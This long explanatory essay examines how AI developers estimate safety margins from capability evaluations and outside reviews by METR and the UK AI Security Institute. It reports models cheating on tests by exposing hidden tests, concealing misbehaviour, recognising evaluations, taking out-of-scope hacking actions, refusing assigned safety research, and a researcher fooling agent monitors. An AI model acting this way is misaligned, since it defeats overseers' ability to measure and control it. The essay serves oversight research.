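So the reply works well when there is a real gap and growth is fairly smooth. In the second row, testing monthly instead of every six months raises the chance of a timely test from 20% to 100%. If growth doubles, doubling the gap makes up for it. But these figures assume that the test always detects the warning sign. If it detects the sign only 70% of the time, and repeating the test gives the same result, monthly testing gives at most a 70% chance of a warning.

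More frequent tests do not help when the warning ability and the dangerous one appear together, and they help little when capability jumps. If a developer's next model is 6.3 points better than its last, as o1-preview was on Epoch AI's index, the developer may never have a finished model inside a 3-point gap to test. Testing checkpoints during training could cover some of the levels in between, but it would not help with a jump that comes from better tools or prompts. Barnett and Thiergart point out that these could improve both abilities at once.

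A lower alert threshold also doesn't help when the two abilities appear together, and it will flag models that turn out to be harmless. Barnett and Thiergart accept these false alarms because they want conservative red lines, which would commit a developer to halt as soon as a test result crosses one and to resume only with a principled argument for safety. A wide buffer gives a developer more time only if the developer responds to the alert, and Barnett and Thiergart expect strong pressure to find a quick, incomplete fix or to dismiss the result because the science of evaluation is young. Bova and colleagues similarly list the dismissal of early warnings as false alarms among the obstacles to effective testing.

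A developer could defend its choice of buffer with a record of how far in advance warning signs of each new ability had appeared. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart wrote that such records did not exist, and doubted that there would be enough generations of models to build one before the models became dangerous. METR's 2025 projections have since provided a small record of forecasts for general ability, but they are little help in estimating the gap between warning signs and a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons.

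The consequences of a late warning also depend on the risk. If the risk is misuse, a thorough test just before release can still catch an ability that earlier tests missed, as long as nobody has already stolen the model. Barnett and Thiergart stress that such a test may come too late for a misaligned model, which could do serious harm during training or while the developer's own staff are using it. For that risk, developers need safeguards in place before any test gives a warning.

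## Why the tests themselves change over time

A developer that repeats a test after six months rarely uses exactly the same version. Evaluators add tasks, correct their scoring and give models better tools, while newer models cheat more or recognise that they are being tested. The score can therefore change without any change in the model's ability, or stay the same despite an improvement. The error formula counts most of this as error in the starting point, but comparing results from two versions of a test also distorts the estimated growth rate.

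### Running out of hard tasks

Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, a better model can't score much higher. METR's tasks roughly reached this point in May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its record of time horizons and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a skilled person that long, and none takes more than 30 hours.

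A time horizon is the task length at which a model's fitted success curve crosses 50%. When the horizon rises beyond the range that the tasks cover well, it can fall even if performance improves. METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, and with so few long tasks to constrain it, the flatter curve crossed 50% later.

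A few tasks can also change the result substantially. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few public research tasks on which the model had done unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects that the drop is just noise from relying on so few of them.

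When a model nears the limit of what a test can measure, the direction of the error depends on the type of score. A percentage score near its maximum hides further progress, so the developer overestimates its safety margin. A time horizon could be too high or too low, although most of the alternative calculations METR tried gave recent models lower values.

Evaluators usually respond by adding harder tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This narrowed the confidence intervals for recent models, but within four months the new suite was also too easy for the strongest model.

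Long tasks also have uncertain lengths. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks on the list are probably shorter than their recorded lengths, because tasks with overestimated lengths are more likely to rank among the longest. When METR counted every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent models' time horizons fell by 10% to 15%.

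### Corrections to the scoring

Evaluators also find mistakes in their own analysis. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected one that had affected all its time horizons. Its software had penalised steep curves, a common technique called regularisation that keeps a fit from following noise too closely. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

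The mistake therefore exaggerated growth as well as the latest values. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at a 131-day doubling time. A developer with an alarm set on the 50% horizon would have erred on the side of caution. But the same flat curves generally made estimates of the 80% horizon too low, so a developer with an alarm on that measure would have had less margin than it thought.

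After a correction like this, the developer also has to recalculate its old results. Suppose it recorded a 10-hour horizon for last year's model and now measures 12 hours for a new one, but the corrected method would put the old model at 8 hours. The real gain is 50%, but using the old record would make it look like 20%. The developer needs to keep the results of every attempt at every task, because it cannot recalculate a horizon from the final figure alone.

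Even after METR corrected the mistake, its estimates depended on which curve it fitted. Other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. The curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used the same slope for every model, whereas METR's standard method estimates a separate slope for each. The alternative estimates mostly fell within the very wide published confidence intervals, and METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

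Comparisons between models are a little more reliable than the values themselves because models' performances are correlated, so part of the error cancels out (METR, 2026). This helps a developer measure how fast its models are improving, but it helps less with estimating a safety margin, which depends on the distance between one model and a fixed threshold.

### Models that cheat

A model can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that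 described the expected answer.

METR could not settle how to count these attempts, and the choice changed the result enormously.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

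At a 131-day doubling time, the lowest figure gives the developer with a 32-hour alarm about six and a half months of margin. By either of the other figures, the model has already passed the alarm.

All three treatments have a bias. A model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, which overstates its ability at software projects. Skill at finding hidden answers still matters in its own right if the danger is hacking. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been most informative about such a strong model.

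METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. This outside check was supposed to correct projections, but it had to rely partly on a projection from that trend.

Evaluators usually deal with cheating by looking for it before they calculate a score. METR flags suspicious attempts with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review them and decide whether to change the score. Any cheating they miss counts as success and makes the model look more capable. If detection improves between two evaluations, the same model will score lower the second time. METR also believes that the prompts and the wording of the instructions affect how often models cheat, so a small clarification of the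 rules could change the result. METR published the score under each way of counting the cheating attempts, which at least shows how much the score depends on that choice.

### The same model under different set-ups

A harness is the software that presents a test's tasks to a model, carries out the model's actions and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness can affect a score. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by ARC Prize, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out by playing. On the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize reported a best score of 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with another called the Provider Adapter.

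With the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserved its private reasoning between steps and condensed long histories into summaries. These features mattered more than how hard the model reasoned. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

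OpenAI had found the same weakness in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the benchmark, which puzzled the company because the model had beaten much more complicated games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to a harness that discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of a long history. Changing both settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support its explanation.

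A restrictive set-up understates what a model can do, and a better one can make old ability look like new progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is an eightfold rise rather than a thirteenfold one.

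ARC Prize now reports both results, clearly labeled. It defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare companies, which is reasonable. A developer estimating its safety margin should rely mainly on the higher score, since its staff and customers will use the model with the better settings.

#### Cheap improvements after training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques such as giving a model tools, prompting it better and choosing the best of several answers. It expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have produced it. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase on the benchmarks they helped with, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

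At the illustrative growth rate of ninefold a year, a fivefold gain equals almost nine months of progress, and a twentyfold gain equals more than sixteen months. One good technique could therefore have used up most or all of the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy without any further training. This applies only to the tasks the technique improves, because Davidson and colleagues found that different techniques help with different tasks.

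Reasoning models have made it especially easy to improve performance after training. Stelling and colleagues noted in 2025 that a user can often get more out of such a model by paying for more inference compute, the computation it uses while answering. They gave one developer's framework only 25% for explaining how its assessments allow for improvements after training.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, measures the gain from extra inference compute. The researchers gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual, condensed the models' histories when they grew too long, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget from the largest in common use to the study's limit.

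| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

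The small gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are unsurprising, because their budgets less than doubled. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain, since it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models.

Differences between model generations matter most for safety margins. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. Suppose an old model scores 40 on a small budget and 44 on a large one, and a new model scores 50 and 64. A developer that always uses the small budget sees a gain of 10 points, when the gain on the large budget is 20. It therefore underestimates both the new model's ability and how fast ability is growing. The risk of underestimating is greatest in hacking, where all ten models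 tested on a separate set of 71 cybersecurity tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting each score against the compute used and comparing model generations across the same wide range of compute. This still gives only a lower bound, because they deliberately chose simple methods. It may also overstate some models' abilities, since in half of the runs on the main benchmarks the software gave the model feedback on whether its answer was correct, which real users often don't have. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with that feedback and only 9 without it.

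### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can distort a result even when the tasks, scoring and set-up are sound. In an experimental training run by OpenAI and Apollo Research, the rate at which the model mentioned being tested reportedly rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives the same final figure. The summary of Hobbhahn's talk attributes a starting level of 1% to 2% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, so the size of the rise within that run is less certain. But OpenAI also found that o3 and its later models reasoned more about grading, rewards and oversight as capability training continued. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

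Newer models do not always mention more often that they are being tested. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise tests less often, or it may recognise them and not mention it. METR raised a similar worry about bad behaviour in general. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour. It thought it might worry more about a later model that showed much less of this behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

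*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell test transcripts from real conversations by showing them a mixture and asking which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. These scores are closer to an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, because asking the question alerts them to the possibility of a test. Models' unprompted remarks about being tested give a lower bound.

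The difference between what a model infers and what it states matters because unstated inferences can still affect its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. The model can still infer from a prompt, almost as well as the original model, that it is being tested.

Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Hobbhahn reports that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. On that evidence, an alignment test makes the model look safer than it is. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. Li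 and colleagues add that a model might behave worse in a test if it thinks its actions have no real consequences. In a capability test, it might deliberately underperform, or use its knowledge of the benchmark to cheat.

Evaluators usually try to make tests more realistic, and those with access to the model's internal workings can also try to suppress its recognition of the test directly. The same paper on disposition drift describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. It is harder to know whether this works on a model that came to recognise tests without being deliberately trained to. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.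 This left the developer without a result, but a result showing no problems could have been more misleading.

### Staff surveys and ratings by models

When tests run out of hard tasks, developers can turn to people's judgement. Anthropic, for example, has polled its staff about how much AI helps them. Such surveys have no maximum score and cover real work, but the respondents and their standards change.

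Suppose 40 of a developer's 100 researchers use AI heavily and say it makes them three times as fast, while the other 60 say 1.5 times. The average is 2.1. If the company then replaces 20 of the light users with heavy ones, the average rises to 2.4, even though the model and each group's estimate are the same.

The expectations of the researchers surveyed also shift. To say how much AI helps them, they have to remember or imagine working without it, which gets harder every year. Some will instead compare the new model with last month's and report a small gain. Others may overstate the help they get because they are excited about a release, or because they count tasks they would never have done by hand. The error may change direction between surveys. Asking the same people the same concrete questions each time reduces the problem, especially if the developer also times some tasks with and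 without AI.

A developer can also have its own models rate work, for example by judging how much of a project AI carried out. This costs little and needs no staff time, but the rating can depend on how the developer words the question and on which model did the work. Li and colleagues found both effects when they asked models whether transcripts came from tests. On two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never identified exchanges as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but it identified most of the same exchanges as tests when asked about their origin. In another experiment, six models judged coding sessions that were all real, and every model rated the sessions produced by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like.

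The same problem could easily arise in ratings of research work, although these experiments did not include any. When a developer replaces both the model that does the work and the model that rates it, a higher rating may reflect better work, a different style or a rater that gives higher scores for the same work.

The developer can separate changes in the projects from changes in the rater by keeping a sample of old work and having the new rater judge it. Suppose the old rater found that AI led 20% of projects in January, and a new rater finds 30% for June. If the new rater finds 26% for January's projects, only 4 of the 10 points come from a change in the projects. People can then rate projects blind to check whether either rater is close to the truth.

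### What repeating a test can reveal

If a developer runs the same test twice on the same model, any difference between the scores comes from chance. Models do not make the same choices every time, and test equipment sometimes fails. Repeating the test reveals this kind of error, and averaging the results reduces it. If every run has a constant error *b* and random variation that is typically *s*, the typical error of an average over *n* runs is

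√(*b*² + *s*²/*n*)

With a constant error of 5 points and random variation of 4, the typical error is 6.4 points for one run and 5.1 for the average of 16. Repeated averages of 16 runs would agree closely with one another but still be about 5 points wrong.

Most of the errors in this section belong to *b*, as the table shows.

| Source of error | What an identical rerun does | What could reveal it |
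|---|---|---|
| Luck in individual attempts | Gives a different score | The rerun itself |
| Too few hard tasks | Repeats the error | Longer or harder tasks |
| Wrong task lengths | Repeats the error | More people timing the tasks |
| Mistake in the analysis | Repeats the error | Someone else analysing the raw results |
| Undetected cheating | Mostly repeats it | People reading the transcripts, or a repaired task |
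| Restrictive set-up | Repeats the error | Another harness or a larger budget |
| Evaluation awareness | Mostly repeats it | Comparison with real use, or suppressing the awareness |
| Shifting judgement | Can repeat it if the raters are the same | Old and new raters judging the same old work |

Even for reducing random error, adding new tasks is often more informative than repeating existing ones. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed at another third. More attempts would mainly add information about the remaining tasks.

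Changing a test can reveal more errors, but the new scores are no longer directly comparable with earlier ones. To adjust for the change, a developer can run the same model on both versions. If the model scores 85 on the old version and 89 on the new one, the developer might add 4 points to other scores from the old version. This works only if the change affects all models equally, but larger token budgets, for example, tend to help newer models more. Running both versions on several generations of models is therefore safer, though it requires the developer to keep its old models available.

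## How an outside check corrects an internal estimate

An outside body makes at least some choices about tasks, tools and scoring differently from the developer, so it can find errors that the developer would repeat by rerunning its own test. The errors it finds depend on what it examines.

| Outside check | What it measures | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Abilities, tendencies, or how well the safeguards resist attack | Skills nobody tested, and models the outsider never received |
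| Reviewing the written argument | How well the evidence supports the stated margin | The model and safeguards themselves |
| Investigating with internal data | Unreleased models, the pace of progress, and safeguards as staff really use them | Whatever the developer withholds |
| Investigating an incident | What a model did and which safeguard failed | Failures that nobody has noticed |

### What each kind of check can correct

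An outside test usually corrects the developer's estimate of the model's capability, which can shrink or widen the safety margin. An outsider with better elicitation will find abilities that the developer missed, which shrinks the margin. An outsider that is stricter about cheating may widen it by discounting successes that the model achieved by cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked had tried to cheat on its hacking tests. Institute staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a score. Asking the models can't replace this review, because they called their own cheating wrong less than half the time.

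Outside tests of a model's tendencies are often less conclusive. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, both from Anthropic, frequently refused to do the work. A refusal doesn't show whether the model would have done the work honestly.

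A review of the developer's written argument involves no new measurement, so it mainly changes how much confidence the stated margin deserves. One example is a review of Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research (METR, May 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that Anthropic had overlooked how AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it.

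METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. On the invented scale, this is like keeping a margin at 8 points but raising its standard deviation (the typical size of the error) from 4 points to 6. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the model has already passed the threshold rises from about 2% to 9%.

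Reviewers can do more when they bring their own measurements. In an earlier review, which covered Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) drew on its estimate of the model's time horizon, preliminary results from unreleased tests, and non-public material from Anthropic.

Outsiders with access to internal systems can measure how well deployed safeguards work. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR (2026). If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have detected the attack almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find the same attack very hard to carry out.

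That conclusion depends on models planning such attacks in writing, where a monitor can read the plan. The British institute found that models often cheated without any written reasoning about it. Cheating on a test takes less planning than disabling a monitoring system, so METR may still be right about current models. But its conclusion will be less reassuring if later models need less written reasoning to plan such attacks.

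Internal data can also cover several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. Such data can also help correct the growth rate, as in METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic's research speed-up.

An incident investigation starts from a known failure, so it can show that a safeguard failed but not how many similar failures remain. For example, Anthropic's search for intrusions by its own models initially missed one. In July, the company reported three intrusions after scanning about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth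 intrusion, by an early version of Opus 4.6, that had gone unnoticed since January.

The outside check helped before METR examined anything, because Anthropic's staff had to gather a complete record for someone else. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four intrusions and nothing else as serious.

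### Combining two estimates

After an outside check, the developer has two estimates of the same margin. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weighted average gives each estimate a weight proportional to the inverse of its variance, the square of its standard deviation:

*m* = (*m*₁/*σ*₁² + *m*₂/*σ*₂²) / (1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two estimates, and *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are their standard deviations. The standard deviation of the combined estimate is

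*σ* = 1 / √(1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²)

Suppose the developer estimates the margin at 8 points with a standard deviation of 4, and the outsider estimates it at 2 points with a standard deviation of 3. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance (1/16 and 1/9) gives the developer 36% of the weight and the outsider 64%. The combined margin is 0.36 × 8 + 0.64 × 2, or about 4.2 points, with a standard deviation of 2.4.

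The new estimate is more precise than either of the old ones, but it implies a chance of about 4% that the model is already past the threshold, nearly double what the developer's own figures implied.

Before averaging the two results, the developer should check whether they are compatible. The standard deviation of the difference between them is √(4² + 3²), or 5 points, so a gap of 6 is unremarkable. A gap of 15 would be three standard deviations, and at least one estimate would then probably be biased or understate its uncertainty. Averaging would hide the problem, so the two teams would do better to compare tasks, tools and transcripts until they know why they disagree.

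### Correcting the growth rate as well

The developer also has to correct the method that produced the wrong number. In the earlier example, the developer measured 85 in January and projected 89.5 for April, but an outsider measured the April checkpoint at 93. If the developer adopts the 93 but keeps its growth rate of 1.5 points a month, it will project 97.5 for July. If capability is really rising by 8 points a quarter, the July model will score 101, which is again 3.5 points above the projection and now over the threshold of 100. The same error will recur every quarter until the developer changes the rate.

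A developer shouldn't always attribute the whole gap between its estimate and the outside result to growth, because the starting measurement may also have been wrong. A reasonable rule is to divide the correction between the two according to how much uncertainty each contributed.

Suppose the developer estimated the earlier margin of 8 points by measuring 12.5 points three months ago and subtracting 1.5 points a month. The initial measurement had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and uncertainty about growth over the three months has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The variances, 5.8 and 10.2, add up to 16, the square of the developer's standard deviation of 4 points. Uncertainty about growth accounts for 64% of the total variance.

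The outside check lowered the estimated margin from 8 points to 4.2, a correction of 3.8. Faster growth over the three months accounts for 64% of the correction, about 2.4 points, which raises the estimated monthly growth rate from 1.5 points to 2.3. A lower starting margin, 11.1 instead of 12.5, accounts for the other 1.4 points. The remaining margin would last 2.8 months at the old rate but only 1.8 at the new one.

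After a single check, this division is partly a guess. A second check helps separate the explanations, because only an error in the rate grows with time.

### Why agreement can prove little

The averaging formula assumes that the developer and the outsider make unrelated mistakes. If both use the same flawed benchmark, they may make the same one. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, with 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always move together. The best weight for the developer's estimate becomes

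*w* = (*σ*₂² − *ρσ*₁*σ*₂) / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂)

and the outsider's estimate gets the rest. The same two estimates, 8 and 2, then combine as follows.

| Correlation between errors | Developer's weight | Combined margin | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 32% | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 0% | 2.0 | 3.0 |

When the two sides' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the developer's estimate adds nothing to the outsider's. This is easiest to miss when the two estimates agree, because the reports look the same whether or not the errors are correlated. If both sides had put the margin at 8 points, the chance that the model was past the threshold would be about 1 in 2,300 with independent errors, but about 1 in 260, nine times as high, with a correlation of 0.75.

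Nobody has measured this correlation for real evaluations, but shared tests and shared data could both produce it. All four of Anthropic's intrusions happened in tests built by the same evaluation partner, which had wrongly connected them to the internet. A second developer or an outside evaluator using that partner's tests could have inherited the same fault. Similarly, a reviewer who works from the developer's scores will usually inherit any mistake in how the developer obtained them. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic also included Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment, which may well identify gaps in the argument but is a poor check on errors that come from trusting Claude.

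A developer also influences the result by deciding what outsiders can see. The British institute had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of models' reasoning about cheating because it lacked full access to those two models' reasoning. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Experts also worry about reviewers' independence because the two companies choose their own reviewers, according to a later Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

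Control over publication matters most when there are several reviewers. Suppose a reviewer endorses a sound estimate 90% of the time and an unsound one 40% of the time. One endorsement then multiplies the odds that the estimate is sound by 2.25. If a developer commissions three independent reviews and publishes only a favourable one, it will have a favourable review to publish 99.9% of the time when its estimate is sound and 78% of the time when it is not. The published endorsement then multiplies the odds by less than 1.3, even if the developer puts no pressure on the reviewers.

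### METR's October review of the misalignment argument

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* had several of these limitations, which METR disclosed at the start. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review.

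Anthropic exercised neither right. It did send comments, and in response METR made minor wording changes and improved one point of its methodology, but changed none of its conclusions. METR had taken on the work before Anthropic offered employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that access five days before the review came out.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. In its May review of the February report, METR had also accepted the rating but criticised the reasoning behind it. Neither review changed a rating, but a developer would be wrong to treat them as endorsements, because it will use the same reasoning on its next model. If the rating was right mainly for reasons the argument left out, the argument will be little help when those reasons no longer apply.

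This kind of review also can't settle the uncertainties Anthropic lists. Anthropic concedes in the August report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular situations and be harder to find than expected. METR could judge whether Anthropic had allowed enough for these possibilities, but it would have needed to test the models or examine internal records to find out how often they occur.

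The affirmation of low risk still has some value, because three specialists read the full internal argument and could have rejected it. But they had no independent measurement of the safety margin, and their evidence came from the company whose estimate they were checking. METR had much deeper access for the report's separate section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found in November that the models had plausibly already crossed their early warning threshold, though it also judged the risk low.

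### What a British test added

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a review of 122 runs of its hacking tests, covering seven models. It found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026). Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both took such actions. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

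Anthropic wrote in a letter to Congress, which it later walked back, that the intrusions in its own tests were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration that had connected the models to the internet, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized the letter in a list that Mowshowitz reproduces, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled it better.

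The misconfiguration does not explain the British result, because UK AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. It stressed that no model had escaped from a sealed environment. A developer that responded to the earlier intrusions only by isolating its tests properly would therefore have left another cause in place. The British incident also added a case to Anthropic's record. The company's assessment of the four intrusions did not cover it, despite the search through 481 million transcripts, but Anthropic said it planned to assess that incident too.

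The test also does not prove that the models had misaligned goals. When the institute questioned models about cheating in its hacking tests, they often described forbidden actions as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. The share of affected runs, one in twelve, combines runs from seven models, so it is not a rate for any particular model.

The institute had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the most the models could do. Its result therefore bears on the models' abilities and tendencies, but not on the protection in customers' versions. The institute saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. A developer should lower its estimate of how reliably its models stay within their instructions, but keep its estimate of the filters unchanged.

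### When the outside result is the weaker one

When a developer and an outside evaluator get different scores for a model's ability, the developer should use the higher one, provided the transcripts show that the successes were real. For example, if the developer's staff get 93 and an outsider with two weeks and a smaller token budget gets 85, the developer should keep the 93. The outsider's independence doesn't make its measurement better, and averaging the scores would discard an ability that someone has already demonstrated. Similarly, one successful attack on a safeguard proves a weakness, whoever carries it out.

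Outside evaluators are often short of time. The British institute warns that faster releases may leave third-party evaluators too little time to verify their results, and that checking for cheating already slows its work. Outside evaluators also make mistakes. The institute once misconfigured a hacking task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. Counting that task as an ordinary failure would have underestimated the model's skill.

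The outsider may also have tested a different version of the model, usually an older and weaker one. Suppose an outsider finds a margin of 10 points, with a standard deviation of 3, on a checkpoint that is two months old. If capability grows by 2.3 points a month, the current model's margin is about 5.4 points. If the growth rate is uncertain by a point a month, the margin's standard deviation rises to about 3.6. The developer should combine these adjusted figures with its own estimate.

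An outside check can also understate a model's safety margin. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR received an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's result would then understate the released model's margin, though it would still be relevant to Anthropic's internal use of the stronger version.

Developers can find reasons of this kind to discount almost any unwelcome result. A developer would be more convincing if it agreed beforehand with the outside evaluator on how to adjust for differences in time, tools and checkpoint, and made the same adjustments when the result was reassuring.

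## The outside check on Anthropic's research speed-up in 2026

Between August and November 2026, METR checked Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR saw results for unreleased models and could compare Anthropic's private estimate with what the company had published. The two organisations largely agreed on how fast Anthropic was progressing, but METR thought the company had understated the pace in public and that Anthropic's models might already have reached a threshold in the company's policy.

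### Why the pace of research matters

If capability starts to grow twice as fast, the safety margin runs out in half the time, whatever the cause. Acceleration caused by AI is a particular worry because it can compound. A company that hires a hundred researchers speeds up once and has to hire again to speed up further, but if AI does part of the research, each better model can help build the next one sooner. Suppose the first new model takes six months to build, and each model makes research 20% faster than the last. The second model then takes five months, the third 4.2 and the fourth 3.5. At that pace, a developer that tests every six months builds almost two new models between tests. METR did its assessment because it feared that such a process could make extreme and dangerous abilities appear suddenly.

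Anthropic's models reach the company's threshold for AI research if they could replace all of its research staff at competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. A doubling with another cause would not meet the second condition. METR calls the threshold an early warning threshold.

### What Anthropic reported in August

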